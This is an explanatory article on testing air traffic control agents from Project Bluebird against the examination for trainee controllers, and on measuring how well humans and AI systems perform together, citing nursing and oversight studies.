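The reply is weaker for rare and dangerous failures, because people often revise a requirement only after something has gone wrong. At Warsaw, investigators identified the faulty assumption after two people had died. Obstacle analysis may find such assumptions earlier, and an override may help when it doesn't, but neither guarantees that the requirements are complete.

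Some needs are hard to express as a numerical threshold. Controllers adjust to how busy a colleague is and how well they know that person's style, and no single timing or count measures this. An organisation can still test whether an agent adjusts in the same way by asking experienced instructors to judge it against written criteria and checking whether their judgements agree.

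## Air traffic control agents tested against the standard for trainee controllers

At the NATS training college, experienced instructors judge trainees against written criteria. Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, adapted the college's first practical examination for AI agents, calling it Machine Basic Training. Carvell and colleagues tested two prototype agents in January 2025, and both failed. A revised version of one agent took the examination again in August and failed only on safety. This is probably the most complete published case of an agent measured against an institution's own requirements.

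### From the regulation to the exercise

The requirements pass through three documents before they reach an examiner:

1. UK Regulation 2015/340 sets the legal requirements for training controllers.
2. CAP 794, published by the Civil Aviation Authority, groups the regulation's objectives by type of control and adds detail.
3. NATS's internal Verification and Cross Reference Index assigns each objective for area control, which handles traffic en route between airports, to a method of teaching and a method of assessment.

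The index assigns 39 objectives, such as "Appreciate relative velocity between aircraft", to practical assessment. Carvell and colleagues left out the written and oral exams, which test trainees' knowledge of aviation law and similar subjects. In 15 workshops, working controllers and instructors then chose which practical objectives to keep for agents. They wanted to drop anything that made an agent harder to build but wasn't part of the core task of keeping aircraft apart. The project also broke the objectives down into finer criteria, taken mostly from a manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

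The published list has 64 criteria, divided among the college's six competencies as follows:

| Competency | Tested | Partly tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Controlling | 19 | 1 | 6 |
| Planning | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Communication | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Human factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 39 criteria in the "Tested" column are not the college's 39 objectives, and the matching totals appear to be a coincidence.

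Communication is almost absent because the agents send instructions to the simulator as text in a fixed format, which leaves an instructor no speech or phraseology to grade. Carvell and colleagues have not yet worked out what human factors, such as a trainee's attitude to training, would mean for a machine, and they call this a critical part of future work.

Leaving out the radio also makes the task easier. The simulator accepts several instructions at once, whereas a controller has to give them one at a time. If each call and reply took 10 seconds, the fifth aircraft in a queue would wait 40 seconds for its instruction. At 450 knots, it would fly 5 nautical miles in that time, which equals the minimum separation between aircraft.

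Coordination is simpler too, because the exercise fixes the transfers to neighbouring sectors in advance. An agent has to deliver each aircraft as agreed but never has to negotiate.

### Hawk, Falcon and their examiners

Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from training materials, expert interviews and instructors' comments on practice exercises. One set resolves conflicts between aircraft, and another is meant to shorten each aircraft's route and reduce the time it spends below its cruising level. For example, if two aircraft need to pass through each other's levels, Hawk can turn both slightly so that they change levels side by side.

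Falcon searches for a plan instead. It represents each aircraft's route as a series of points with a level at each. An optimisation algorithm, CMA-ES, generates many variations of the plan, scores them for safety and efficiency, and concentrates its search around the better ones. Falcon requires every plan to meet the agreed exit from the sector.

Developers can run about 30 practice exercises as often as they like, but agents, like trainees, do not see the examination exercises in advance. Each agent controls three 30-minute examination exercises while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

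A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, but human trainees are expected to get nearly full marks, and the assessor examines the reasons for every lower grade. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a repeated error or a flaw in technique may.

| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
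|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Hawk's developers used the written reports to improve the agent. In January, the assessor found three cases of aircraft missing their exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. Hawk had not tried to make that aircraft circle as it descended. The assessor also thought Hawk's plans were short-term. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it gave exit levels more priority, spotted conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level, and the assessor noted the earlier planning.

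Some of this improvement may be specific to the examination. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exercises. If Hawk sat the same three in August, its developers had already read detailed reports on its mistakes in them, even though Hawk itself had never had access to them. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how well the changes generalise.

Richard Cannon of NATS explains one of the January failures differently. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for the air navigation industry body CANSO, he says one agent struggled with long-term planning because the team had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exercise in real time. He blames processing power, not the agent's method. The agent was probably Falcon, since Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance. Faster code might well improve Falcon's planning grade, but it would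 not by itself make Falcon choose the orderly techniques that the college teaches.

### Separation maintained and separation ensured

Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the minimum distance, but the assessor failed it on safety because there were "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk also kept aircraft separated throughout, but the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, for which Hawk added the necessary headings only afterwards.

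Suppose aircraft A is cruising at 30,000 feet. Aircraft B is at 26,000 feet, its pilot wants to climb to 34,000, and the two paths will cross in four minutes. An agent predicts that B will climb at 2,000 feet a minute, so it clears B to 34,000 feet. If the prediction is right, B will be 4,000 feet above A when their paths cross. But if B is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, both aircraft will be at 30,000 feet at that point. Another instruction could prevent a collision if the pilot hears it and acts in time.

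A controller using the college's method could clear B to 29,000 feet, then let it continue climbing once the paths had crossed. This takes an extra instruction and keeps B at a less efficient level for a few minutes. But B stays at least 1,000 feet below A however slowly it climbs, even if the radio fails after the pilot has received the clearance.

When B climbs as predicted, neither method produces a loss of separation. A tester who counted only losses would give both a perfect score, and might prefer the direct climb because it saves fuel. An agent that searches for the most efficient plan with no predicted loss will also choose the direct climb.

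The difference can be written with a measure of distance, *d*, for each pair of aircraft. Let *d* be the larger of their horizontal distance divided by 5 nautical miles and their vertical distance divided by 1,000 feet. The pair is separated when *d* is at least 1. Separation is maintained in a run if

d(t) ≥ 1 at every time t

Separation is ensured after a clearance at time *s* if

d(t | no instruction after s, conditions w) ≥ 1 for every t after s and every plausible w

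Here *w* includes climb rate, wind and the pilot's response time. Maintained separation depends only on what happened in the run, while ensured separation also depends on what could have happened. A tester could estimate ensured separation by pausing the simulator after each clearance and running the traffic forward many times without further instructions. Someone would still have to decide which conditions are plausible, such as how slow a climb to allow for. In the examination, instructors make that judgement from experience.

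### Do instructors agree with one another?

The test relies on judgement, so it is of little use if the result depends on which instructor is grading. To check for this, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each run independently.

The instructors' rankings of the performances had a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59, which measures agreement between pairs of instructors, and a Kendall's W of 0.64, which measures agreement across the whole group. Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical. When the researchers shuffled each instructor's scores at random many times, agreement was always clearly lower, so chance does not explain the result.

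The two figures are close to being the same piece of evidence. With *m* instructors and no tied ranks, they are related by

mean rho = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

For seven instructors, a W of 0.64 gives a mean rho of 0.58. Both statistics compare the order in which instructors ranked the runs and ignore how severely they graded. If one instructor graded every run a step lower than another, their rankings would match perfectly, but a borderline candidate might pass with one and fail with the other. Carvell and colleagues also calculated intraclass correlations, including one that counts such differences. They say the results were similar but do not give the values.

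Agreement of 0.59 is moderate, and it matters more in the examination than the reliability study might suggest, because only one instructor watches each run. The average of seven instructors' grades would be much steadier. The assessor's review of all three reports should correct some errors, but the study did not test whether two assessors would reach the same final pass-or-fail decision.

The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees. This suggests that they could apply the criteria to a machine, but not that the criteria are fair to one, because seven instructors who all distrusted an unfamiliar technique would also agree about it.

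### How accurate is the simulator?

The agents took the examination in BluebirdDT, a digital twin (a software copy of the airspace and its traffic). The college designs each exercise around particular conflicts, so a small difference in how aircraft fly could remove a conflict or create one.

To check for this, Carvell and colleagues took records of human trainees doing the three exercises on the college's own simulator. They gave BluebirdDT the same instructions and compared the flight paths:

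| Exercise | Trainee runs | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The error limits were 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation minimum in each case. Instructors suggested them as errors unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict, and the researchers manually checked every aircraft that exceeded them. The limits are generous, because two aircraft each 2.5 miles out in opposite directions could close a 5-mile gap entirely. But the average errors are far smaller, which supports the claim that the agents faced much the same exercises as the trainees.

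The check used trainees' instructions, so it is less informative about Falcon, whose unusual routes might expose errors that ordinary routes do not. It also compared two simulators with each other, so it does not show how closely either matches real aircraft.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, distinguish the twin's accuracy from its fidelity. Accuracy is how closely its output matches the true data. Fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing. BluebirdDT could predict every flight path accurately and still lack fidelity for testing an agent, because it lets the agent instruct several aircraft at once. Keane and colleagues set out the evidence needed to assure the twin for its intended use, but do not yet claim to have done so.

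### What a pass would mean

Basic is the first stage of a controller's training. Trainees who pass it must still take further courses, then train on a particular sector and show they are competent there before they can control it alone. An agent that passed Machine Basic Training would have demonstrated the fundamentals in a fictional sector, without using the radio. Three half-hour exercises would also provide little evidence about rare failures, and because the agent works alone, a pass would not show that it could share a sector with a controller.

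The lack of a fixed pass mark makes results harder to compare. A team at another organisation could not tell from its agent's grades whether NATS would have passed it, and the college's exercises are confidential. But a fixed number of permitted errors would also be flawed, because an unsafe clearance matters more than an untidy route. The written reasons let a reader who disagrees with a grade see why it was given.

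A pass could still be useful to the people who might work with the agent. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers who don't know a colleague well rely on their trust in that colleague's training and validation. An agent that had met the same standard might earn some of that trust, as long as controllers knew which parts it had skipped.

### Must an agent control traffic like a person?

Testing agents with an examination designed for people risks penalising sound techniques that people do not use. An agent might separate six aircraft by turning each a few degrees, where a controller would turn one aircraft much further. The agent's plan could be safe and save fuel, but an instructor who had never seen traffic handled that way might give the agent a low mark for controlling.

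The objection is weaker for safety than for controlling. Fail-safe clearances protect against slow climbs, changes of wind and lost radio calls, which can happen whether a person or a machine gives the instructions. A machine's ability to calculate faster than a person does not make the pilot respond faster. Falcon would therefore need to ensure separation even in a sector that no human ever had to control.

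Orderly, familiar technique matters when people have to understand the traffic. Procter and Rouncefield describe two likely ways of using agents. In one, the agent controls the sector and a controller steps in when a proposed action seems wrong. In the other, the controller is in charge and the agent makes recommendations. Either way, the controller has to judge each action quickly, and in the first case may also have to take over everything the agent has started. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* adds that optimised routes can be hard to put into the standard phrases that controllers use on the radio.

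A better display might make unfamiliar plans easier to follow. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* by having controllers think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon. The display highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, those that restricted what the agent could safely do with a given aircraft. It also drew Falcon's complete plan. Hawk had no such plan to show, so the controllers inferred its intentions from a list of its recent clearances.

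The highlighting helped controllers diagnose mistakes. For instance, Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to close a gap of 5 nautical miles. The controllers also saw Hawk keep an aircraft on assigned headings when they would have returned it to its own navigation, and they could not work out why.

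Falcon's display gave the controllers more information, but they found Hawk easier to understand. One comment about Falcon's display was that it was "a lot to interpret". Seeing an agent's reasoning did not necessarily make the controllers trust it, and they became more negative as they watched an agent repeat a mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust transparent and safe behaviour if it falls short of their professional standards.

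These findings are preliminary, and the controllers only watched the agents. The findings still support grading technique for agents that will work with people, because a display did not remove the need for recognisable control. It is not yet known how much an unfamiliar technique slows an actual takeover. If controllers could take over from Falcon as quickly and safely as from Hawk, the case for marking Falcon down on technique would be much weaker.

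### Mallard and the search for later results

A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, checks for something close to ensured separation before it acts. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a cycle that repeats every few seconds:

1. Mallard drafts the most efficient plan for each aircraft, as if there were no conflicts.
2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, varying the wind and the pilots' response times. It also simulates 15 minutes in which aircraft receive no further instructions.
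3. It takes the earliest conflict and tries standard remedies in a fixed order. For two aircraft meeting head-on, it begins by moving them into parallel lanes, then tries a descent and then a climb.
4. It simulates all the traffic again after each change. If a remedy causes another conflict, Mallard tries to solve that too, and goes back to try a different remedy if it has not found a safe plan after three changes.
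5. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft. If it finds none, it sends the conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

In the earlier example, the simulation should reject B's direct climb if the simulated climbs include one at 1,000 feet a minute. If they are all faster, Mallard could make the same mistake as the agent that cleared B all the way up. The examination might not reveal this, because Mallard's planning and the examination both use BluebirdDT, so an error in how the twin models aircraft would affect both in the same way. Testing Mallard on the college's own simulator, or against recorded flights, would be a more independent check.

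Mallard also solves a simpler problem than today's controllers do. It relies on fixed GPS-guided routes with parallel lanes, and its developers would hand control back to people if severe weather made those routes unusable. Controllers who reviewed its logic with the developers said it broadly matched their own reasoning. As of January 2026, Mallard had handled only a few of the training scenarios and had yet to take the full examination.

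Project Bluebird does not appear to have published any examination grades since Hawk's in August 2025. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports prizes for the project but no new results. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching example, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an agent has passed Machine Basic Training and is starting a supervised trial.

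The project also planned a live "shadow" trial for 2026, which Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive live data from the operations room and give instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft, while human controllers handled the real ones. In an earlier trial with recorded flights, an agent controlled traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers worked the airspace above it. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the article gives no grades.

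A shadow trial would test an agent on real traffic without putting anybody at risk. But the simulated aircraft stop matching the real ones as soon as the agent and the controller give different instructions. From then on, the agent's result depends on the digital twin's predictions, and nobody can observe how the real aircraft would have responded to the agent's instructions.

Project Bluebird has since released *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the twin, and is running a public competition to build agents for it. Outside developers can now test agents in a common environment, but few will have a certified assessor to grade the results. They will need numerical measures that detect when separation is not ensured, and Carvell and colleagues are still developing these measures.

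## Measuring the human and the agent together

Hawk and Falcon each controlled their sector alone, so their grades don't show whether a controller working with either agent would do better than the controller or the agent alone. *Joint performance* is the result that a human and an agent achieve together. To judge it, a tester needs results on comparable work from the human alone, the agent alone, and the two together.

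### Two comparisons instead of one

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, turn the three results into a rule for deciding whether to keep a joint arrangement. For each task, let T be the joint result, H the result of the human alone and A the result of the agent alone. The arrangement then has two average gains:

gain over the human = average of (T − H)

gain over the agent = average of (T − A)

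An organisation should keep the arrangement only if both gains exceed minimums that it set beforehand, which may be zero.

A trial that only compares people with and without AI help can show a benefit but miss that the model does better alone. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies in which clinicians assessed chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without help from an AI model. The data covered six settings and 8,723 individual judgements. In all six settings, clinicians with help did better on average than clinicians without it, but worse than the model alone. In one of the melanoma settings, help raised the clinicians' score by 0.084 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model alone scored another 0.021 higher.

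A programming benchmark gave the opposite result. The agent alone completed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone completed 18.89%, and people working with the agent completed 31.11%.

The medical result concerns a single judgement about a single case, so it doesn't show that hospitals should remove the clinicians. The law may also require a clinician to make the decision. Even then, the model's own score is useful because it shows that clinicians are losing some of the value of its advice. A pair can beat both alternatives and still miss more emergencies than the hospital's requirement allows, so beating them is not enough for sociotechnical alignment.

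### Reliance, workload and awareness

A person who works with an agent can go wrong by trusting it too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A tester can tell them apart by recording the person's first judgement, the advice and the final decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) uses these three items to classify patterns of reliance. A nurse who is right at first but ends up wrong after seeing wrong advice has over-relied. A nurse who starts out wrong and sticks to that judgement despite correct advice has under-relied.

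*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common summary measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to match the advice. For answers on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a nurse rates concern about a patient at 3, a program suggests 8 and the nurse settles on 6, the weight given to the advice is 0.6, because the nurse moved three of the five points towards it. This weight doesn't show whether the nurse was sensible to change the rating, because the program may have been wrong. Testers therefore need separate results for correct and incorrect advice.

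Asking people for a first judgement, before they see the advice, may change how they behave. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) suggests this step as a possible way to preserve people's independent corrections. A test that includes it could make staff look more independent than they would be on a ward where the advice appears immediately. One way to avoid this problem is to compare people who see the advice from the start with people who never see it.

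Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of a programming agent, used NASA-TLX after each task. This questionnaire asks about mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Testers should also record how long people spend checking and correcting the agent. Too little work can also be a problem, because a controller with nothing to do for an hour may lose track of the traffic.

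Keeping track of the traffic is part of *situation awareness*. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses Mica Endsley's account of it, which has three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. To measure all three, a tester can freeze a simulator, hide the display and ask the controller which aircraft are in the sector, which two are in conflict and where they will be in three minutes.

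An agent's expectations about the future may also differ from the controller's. Lou and colleagues propose measuring *projection congruence*, the degree to which human and AI anticipate similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. They want to compare the range of futures each considers possible, and to repeat the comparison because an agent may revise its plan. They have not tested the measure. It would be easier to try on Falcon, which produces a complete plan, than on Hawk, which does not.

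High congruence would help a controller take over, but it would not show that the plan was safe. If the controller and the agent both wrongly expect a heavy aircraft to climb quickly, they agree, but neither will notice the conflict caused by its slow climb.

### The nursing experiment

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested what happens when people get good and bad advice from the same kind of program. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen showed each patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants rated their concern on a scale up to 10, and a good rating was high for an emergency and low for any other patient.

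The researchers compared four displays:

- the patient's data with no AI assistance;
- the data with a prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- the data with annotations by the AI program, highlighting what was relevant to the patient's condition;
- the data with both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

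These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap that participants without AI put between emergencies and other patients. If they rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 3, the gap would be 4 points. A 100% loss would then mean that a misleading prediction moved concern 4 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency got the rating of a stable patient. The percentages don't show how many emergencies participants would have missed, because participants only rated their concern and did not decide whether to call a doctor.

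The annotations did little to protect people from a bad prediction. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, and on their own they had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction, which appeared on the screen as a solid red bar.

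The program did badly on some cases that participants handled easily without it. When those cases came with misleading predictions, participants got them wrong too, even though each should have been able to make up for the other's weaknesses. Participants could not reliably tell which predictions were wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods say their follow-up analysis does not point to laziness or to a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the program.

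An average would hide much of this. At the middle of each range, the best kind of prediction brings a gain of 60% and the worst kind a loss of 108%. A program that gave the best kind nine times out of ten and the worst kind once would show an average gain of about 43%. A hospital that saw only this figure would not know that one patient in ten was getting roughly the opposite of the right rating.

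From these results, the researchers derive two minimum requirements for evaluation, which Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises:

1. Evaluate people and AI together, not separately.
2. Test them across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

Their method, Joint Activity Testing, does both by giving people increasingly difficult cases and reporting separately how they perform when the AI does well, moderately and badly. The laboratory began developing it in 2020, and most of its studies have had only 20 to 30 participants. In AI Frontiers, the researchers call joint testing the only reliable way at present to predict how an AI system will affect real work. They have an interest in saying so, but they also admit that their method is slow, expensive and hard to run without expertise. They are building software and writing a guide to make it easier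 to use.

The experiment is good evidence that bad predictions can mislead people who would have judged correctly alone, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a hospital. Most participants were undergraduates. The analysis took account of clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show that practising nurses would be misled as badly. Participants also saw only a record, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague.

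Air traffic controllers learn when their conflict-warning tool is likely to be wrong, but ten cases gave participants little chance to learn this about the program. With more practice, nurses might resist bad predictions better, but they might also stop checking, especially if the program was nearly always right. The program only gave advice, so the experiment does not show how well nurses would catch the mistakes of an agent that had already started to act.

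### When both make the same mistake

Whether a pair misses fewer emergencies than a nurse alone depends on how the nurse responds to the agent. Let *a* be the share of emergencies that the agent misses, *m* the share of those that the nurse misses too, and *r* the share of the agent's correct alerts that the nurse wrongly overrules. Then

share the pair misses = a × m + (1 − a) × r

Suppose a nurse alone misses 10% of emergencies. When working with the agent, the nurse misses 60% of the emergencies that the agent misses, and overrules 2% of its correct alerts. The result for four agents is:

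| Agent alone misses | Nurse alone misses | Pair misses | Does the pair beat both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 3.7% | No, the agent alone is better |
| 5% | 10% | 4.9% | Yes, barely |
| 12% | 10% | 9.0% | Yes |
| 15% | 10% | 10.7% | No, the nurse alone is better |

With these values, the pair beats both alternatives only if the agent misses between about 4.8% and 13.8% of emergencies. The limits depend on the nurse as much as on the agent. If a better display or training reduced *m* from 60% to 50%, the pair with the worst agent would miss 9.2% of emergencies and so beat the nurse alone.

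The calculation leaves out false alarms. An agent that raised the alarm for every patient would miss nobody, but nurses would soon start to ignore it and *r* would rise. A tester therefore has to measure false alarms too, and cannot assume that *r* will stay the same when the agent's settings change.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) proposes that benchmarks should measure the joint reliability of a human and an AI system. Radpour criticizes a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged models unsafe because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards, and argues that an imperfect model can still make a laboratory safer by catching hazards that a tired researcher overlooks. The table supports this argument, because the agent that misses 12% of emergencies is worse than the nurse but still improves the result.

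Radpour miscalculates how much safety an agent adds. In one example, a person identifies 80% of hazards and a model 70%. Radpour multiplies the miss rates, 20% and 30%, to get a joint failure rate of 6%. This is correct only if the model's misses are independent of the person's and the person acts on every correct warning. The same method predicts that the nurse and the agent that misses 15% will together miss 1.5% of emergencies instead of 10.7%.

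Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to a wrong answer, and calls this the most dangerous situation. But Radpour also says that the errors of an AI system in an advisory role remain "largely uncorrelated" with human lapses of attention. The experiment by Shi and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was safe. On each question, they compared the most common answer among three workers with the answer of a model, Sonnet.

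Without assistance, the workers were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13%. Both were wrong on 22%, partly because some questions are hard for everyone. When the workers chose from up to three answers that Sonnet suggested, the share that both got wrong rose to about 28%.

Workers correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when they worked alone, but only 20.6% when they saw its suggestions. A second kind of assistance, in which the model Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks, similarly lowered their accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong. Workers' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second. Their gains on questions the model got right roughly offset their losses on questions it got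 wrong, where their corrections would have been most useful.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that assistance caused the change. The workers also were not nurses or engineers. But the results show why a tester needs to measure how people do on the same cases without the agent. If people miss an emergency with or without the agent, the case is hard and they may need better information. If they miss it only with the agent, the problem is how they use its advice.

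This gets worse when the person and the agent rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who wrongly treat the AI's judgement as independent of their own, and so count the same evidence twice. For example, if a loose sensor gives a normal oxygen reading, the nurse and the agent may both conclude that the patient is stable. The nurse then becomes more confident because the agent agrees, although both are relying on the same faulty reading.

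Radpour's idea that people and machines fail differently still has some merit. Shi and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between people and models (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). Someone who always knew whether to believe the workers or Sonnet would have been right on 78% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. In practice, nobody always knows this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human-model pairings, and even the best selection rule for each did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. A benchmark of joint reliability is a good idea if it measures what pairs actually achieve, because multiplying two separate scores will usually overstate it.

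### Choosing which baselines to run

Once an agent is in use, the organisation sees only the results that the human and the agent produce together. To learn how either would have done alone, it has to run tasks again, which Khosravi and Huo call a replay. A replay by the agent takes computing time, but one by a human may take hours of an expert's work, so an organisation can seldom replay every task.

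Their method, TEAM-DESIGN (September 2026), decides which replays to buy:

1. Run a small pilot in which every task is done by the human, the agent and the pair.
2. Use the pilot to estimate both gains, and to learn which tasks have results that are hard to predict.
3. Give each task in the main evaluation one probability of a human replay and another of an agent replay.
4. Draw the replays at random using those probabilities, and run them.
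5. Keep the joint arrangement only if the lower 95% confidence bound for each gain is above its minimum.

The probability of a replay rises with the square root of how hard its result is to predict and falls with the square root of its cost. All else equal, a human replay that costs nine times as much as an agent replay is a third as likely. The method also allocates more money to whichever comparison is harder to settle, because the arrangement has to pass both. For example, if a pair clearly beats the nurse but only just beats the agent, most of the money should go to agent replays.

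Choosing tasks unevenly would normally distort the averages, so the method predicts each missing result from the pilot and then adjusts for the prediction errors found in the replays. A task with a 20% chance of replay counts five times in the adjustment because it represents itself and four similar tasks that nobody replayed. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

When one comparison was much harder than the other, 77.1% of simulations using TEAM-DESIGN correctly found that the pair beat both alternatives, compared with 65.1% using Neyman allocation at the same cost. Neyman allocation is a standard method that does not account for how close each comparison is to its threshold. When the comparisons were equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse, at 39.1% against 44.4%. It is therefore most useful to an organisation that already has some reason to expect one comparison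 to be close.

The method cannot make up for having too few replays. In a test based on the chest X-ray study, with a fifth of the possible replays, its typical error in estimating the harder gain was 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for the standard method. The gain itself was only about 0.010, so even the better estimate could easily have had the wrong sign.

Replays work well for tasks like reading X-rays, because a radiologist who has not seen an image can read it months later and the image will be the same. They are harder to use when a situation can't be restored. A patient can't be returned to an earlier condition, and in air traffic control, each clearance changes the traffic that the next one has to deal with. Replaying such work requires a simulator, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of the simulation. TEAM-DESIGN also estimates average gains, which can hide rare disasters.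 To meet the second requirement of Morey, Rayo and Woods, an organisation would have to evaluate the cases where the agent does badly separately.

### Reliance changes with experience

How a person works with an agent on the first day may not predict how they work with it on the hundredth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

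They define four effects, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a hospital measures the share of emergencies that comparable groups of nurses catch in the same month:

| Group of nurses | Emergencies caught |
|---|---|
| Never had the predictions | 90% |
| Seeing the predictions for the first time | 94% |
| Have had the predictions for six months | 88% |
| Had the predictions for six months and have just lost them | 85% |

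The *immediate effect* is a gain of 4 percentage points, from 90% to 94%. The *habituation effect* is a loss of 6 points, from 94% to 88%. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, a loss of 2 points compared with never introducing the predictions. The *skilling effect* is the difference between nurses who have just lost the predictions and nurses who never had them, here a loss of 5 points. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect.

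An agent's effect on human skills matters most when the agent can fail or hand work back. A controller who can no longer manage a busy sector unaided is a poor safeguard, even if the controller and agent normally perform well together.

Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether a person gets assistance. But someone who gets it in half of all cases doesn't develop the same habits as someone who always has it. In a simplified model by Wang and Baiocchi, people grow more likely to agree with an algorithm the more they use it. If constant use makes them 20 percentage points more likely to agree with an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 18 points from the cases where it is right and falls by 2 from the others, for a net gain of 16. A long trial that gave assistance in half the cases would find only 8 of those points. The net gain could also obscure the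 fact that people had become 20 points worse at catching the algorithm's mistakes.

Their alternative is the *stepped double wedge* design. Some people have assistance throughout the trial, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. At any point, the researchers can compare new users, experienced users, former users and people who have never used it.

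In simulations of growing over-reliance where habits changed strongly, the design needed about 175 participants to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment. When the change was half as large, it needed about 830. An air traffic unit is unlikely to have that many controllers. When there are few participants, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial in which each person either always or never has assistance. That trial can measure the overall effect but cannot separate its parts.

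They also assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and gives one definite recommendation. Agents built on language models often violate both assumptions, because developers update them and some adapt to their users. An organisation could freeze the version during the trial, but if the agent remembers its users, the researchers would still be measuring a user and an agent that change together.

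### When the operator only supervises

Some agents do the whole task, and the operator steps in only if something looks wrong. The operator may have no advice to accept or reject, so the usual measures of reliance do not apply. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch such an agent's errors by reviewing its output, so they have to supervise it while it works.

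Dissanayake and colleagues show how badly people can supervise an agent when nothing looks wrong. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks the code was correct, in another third it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in the rest it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

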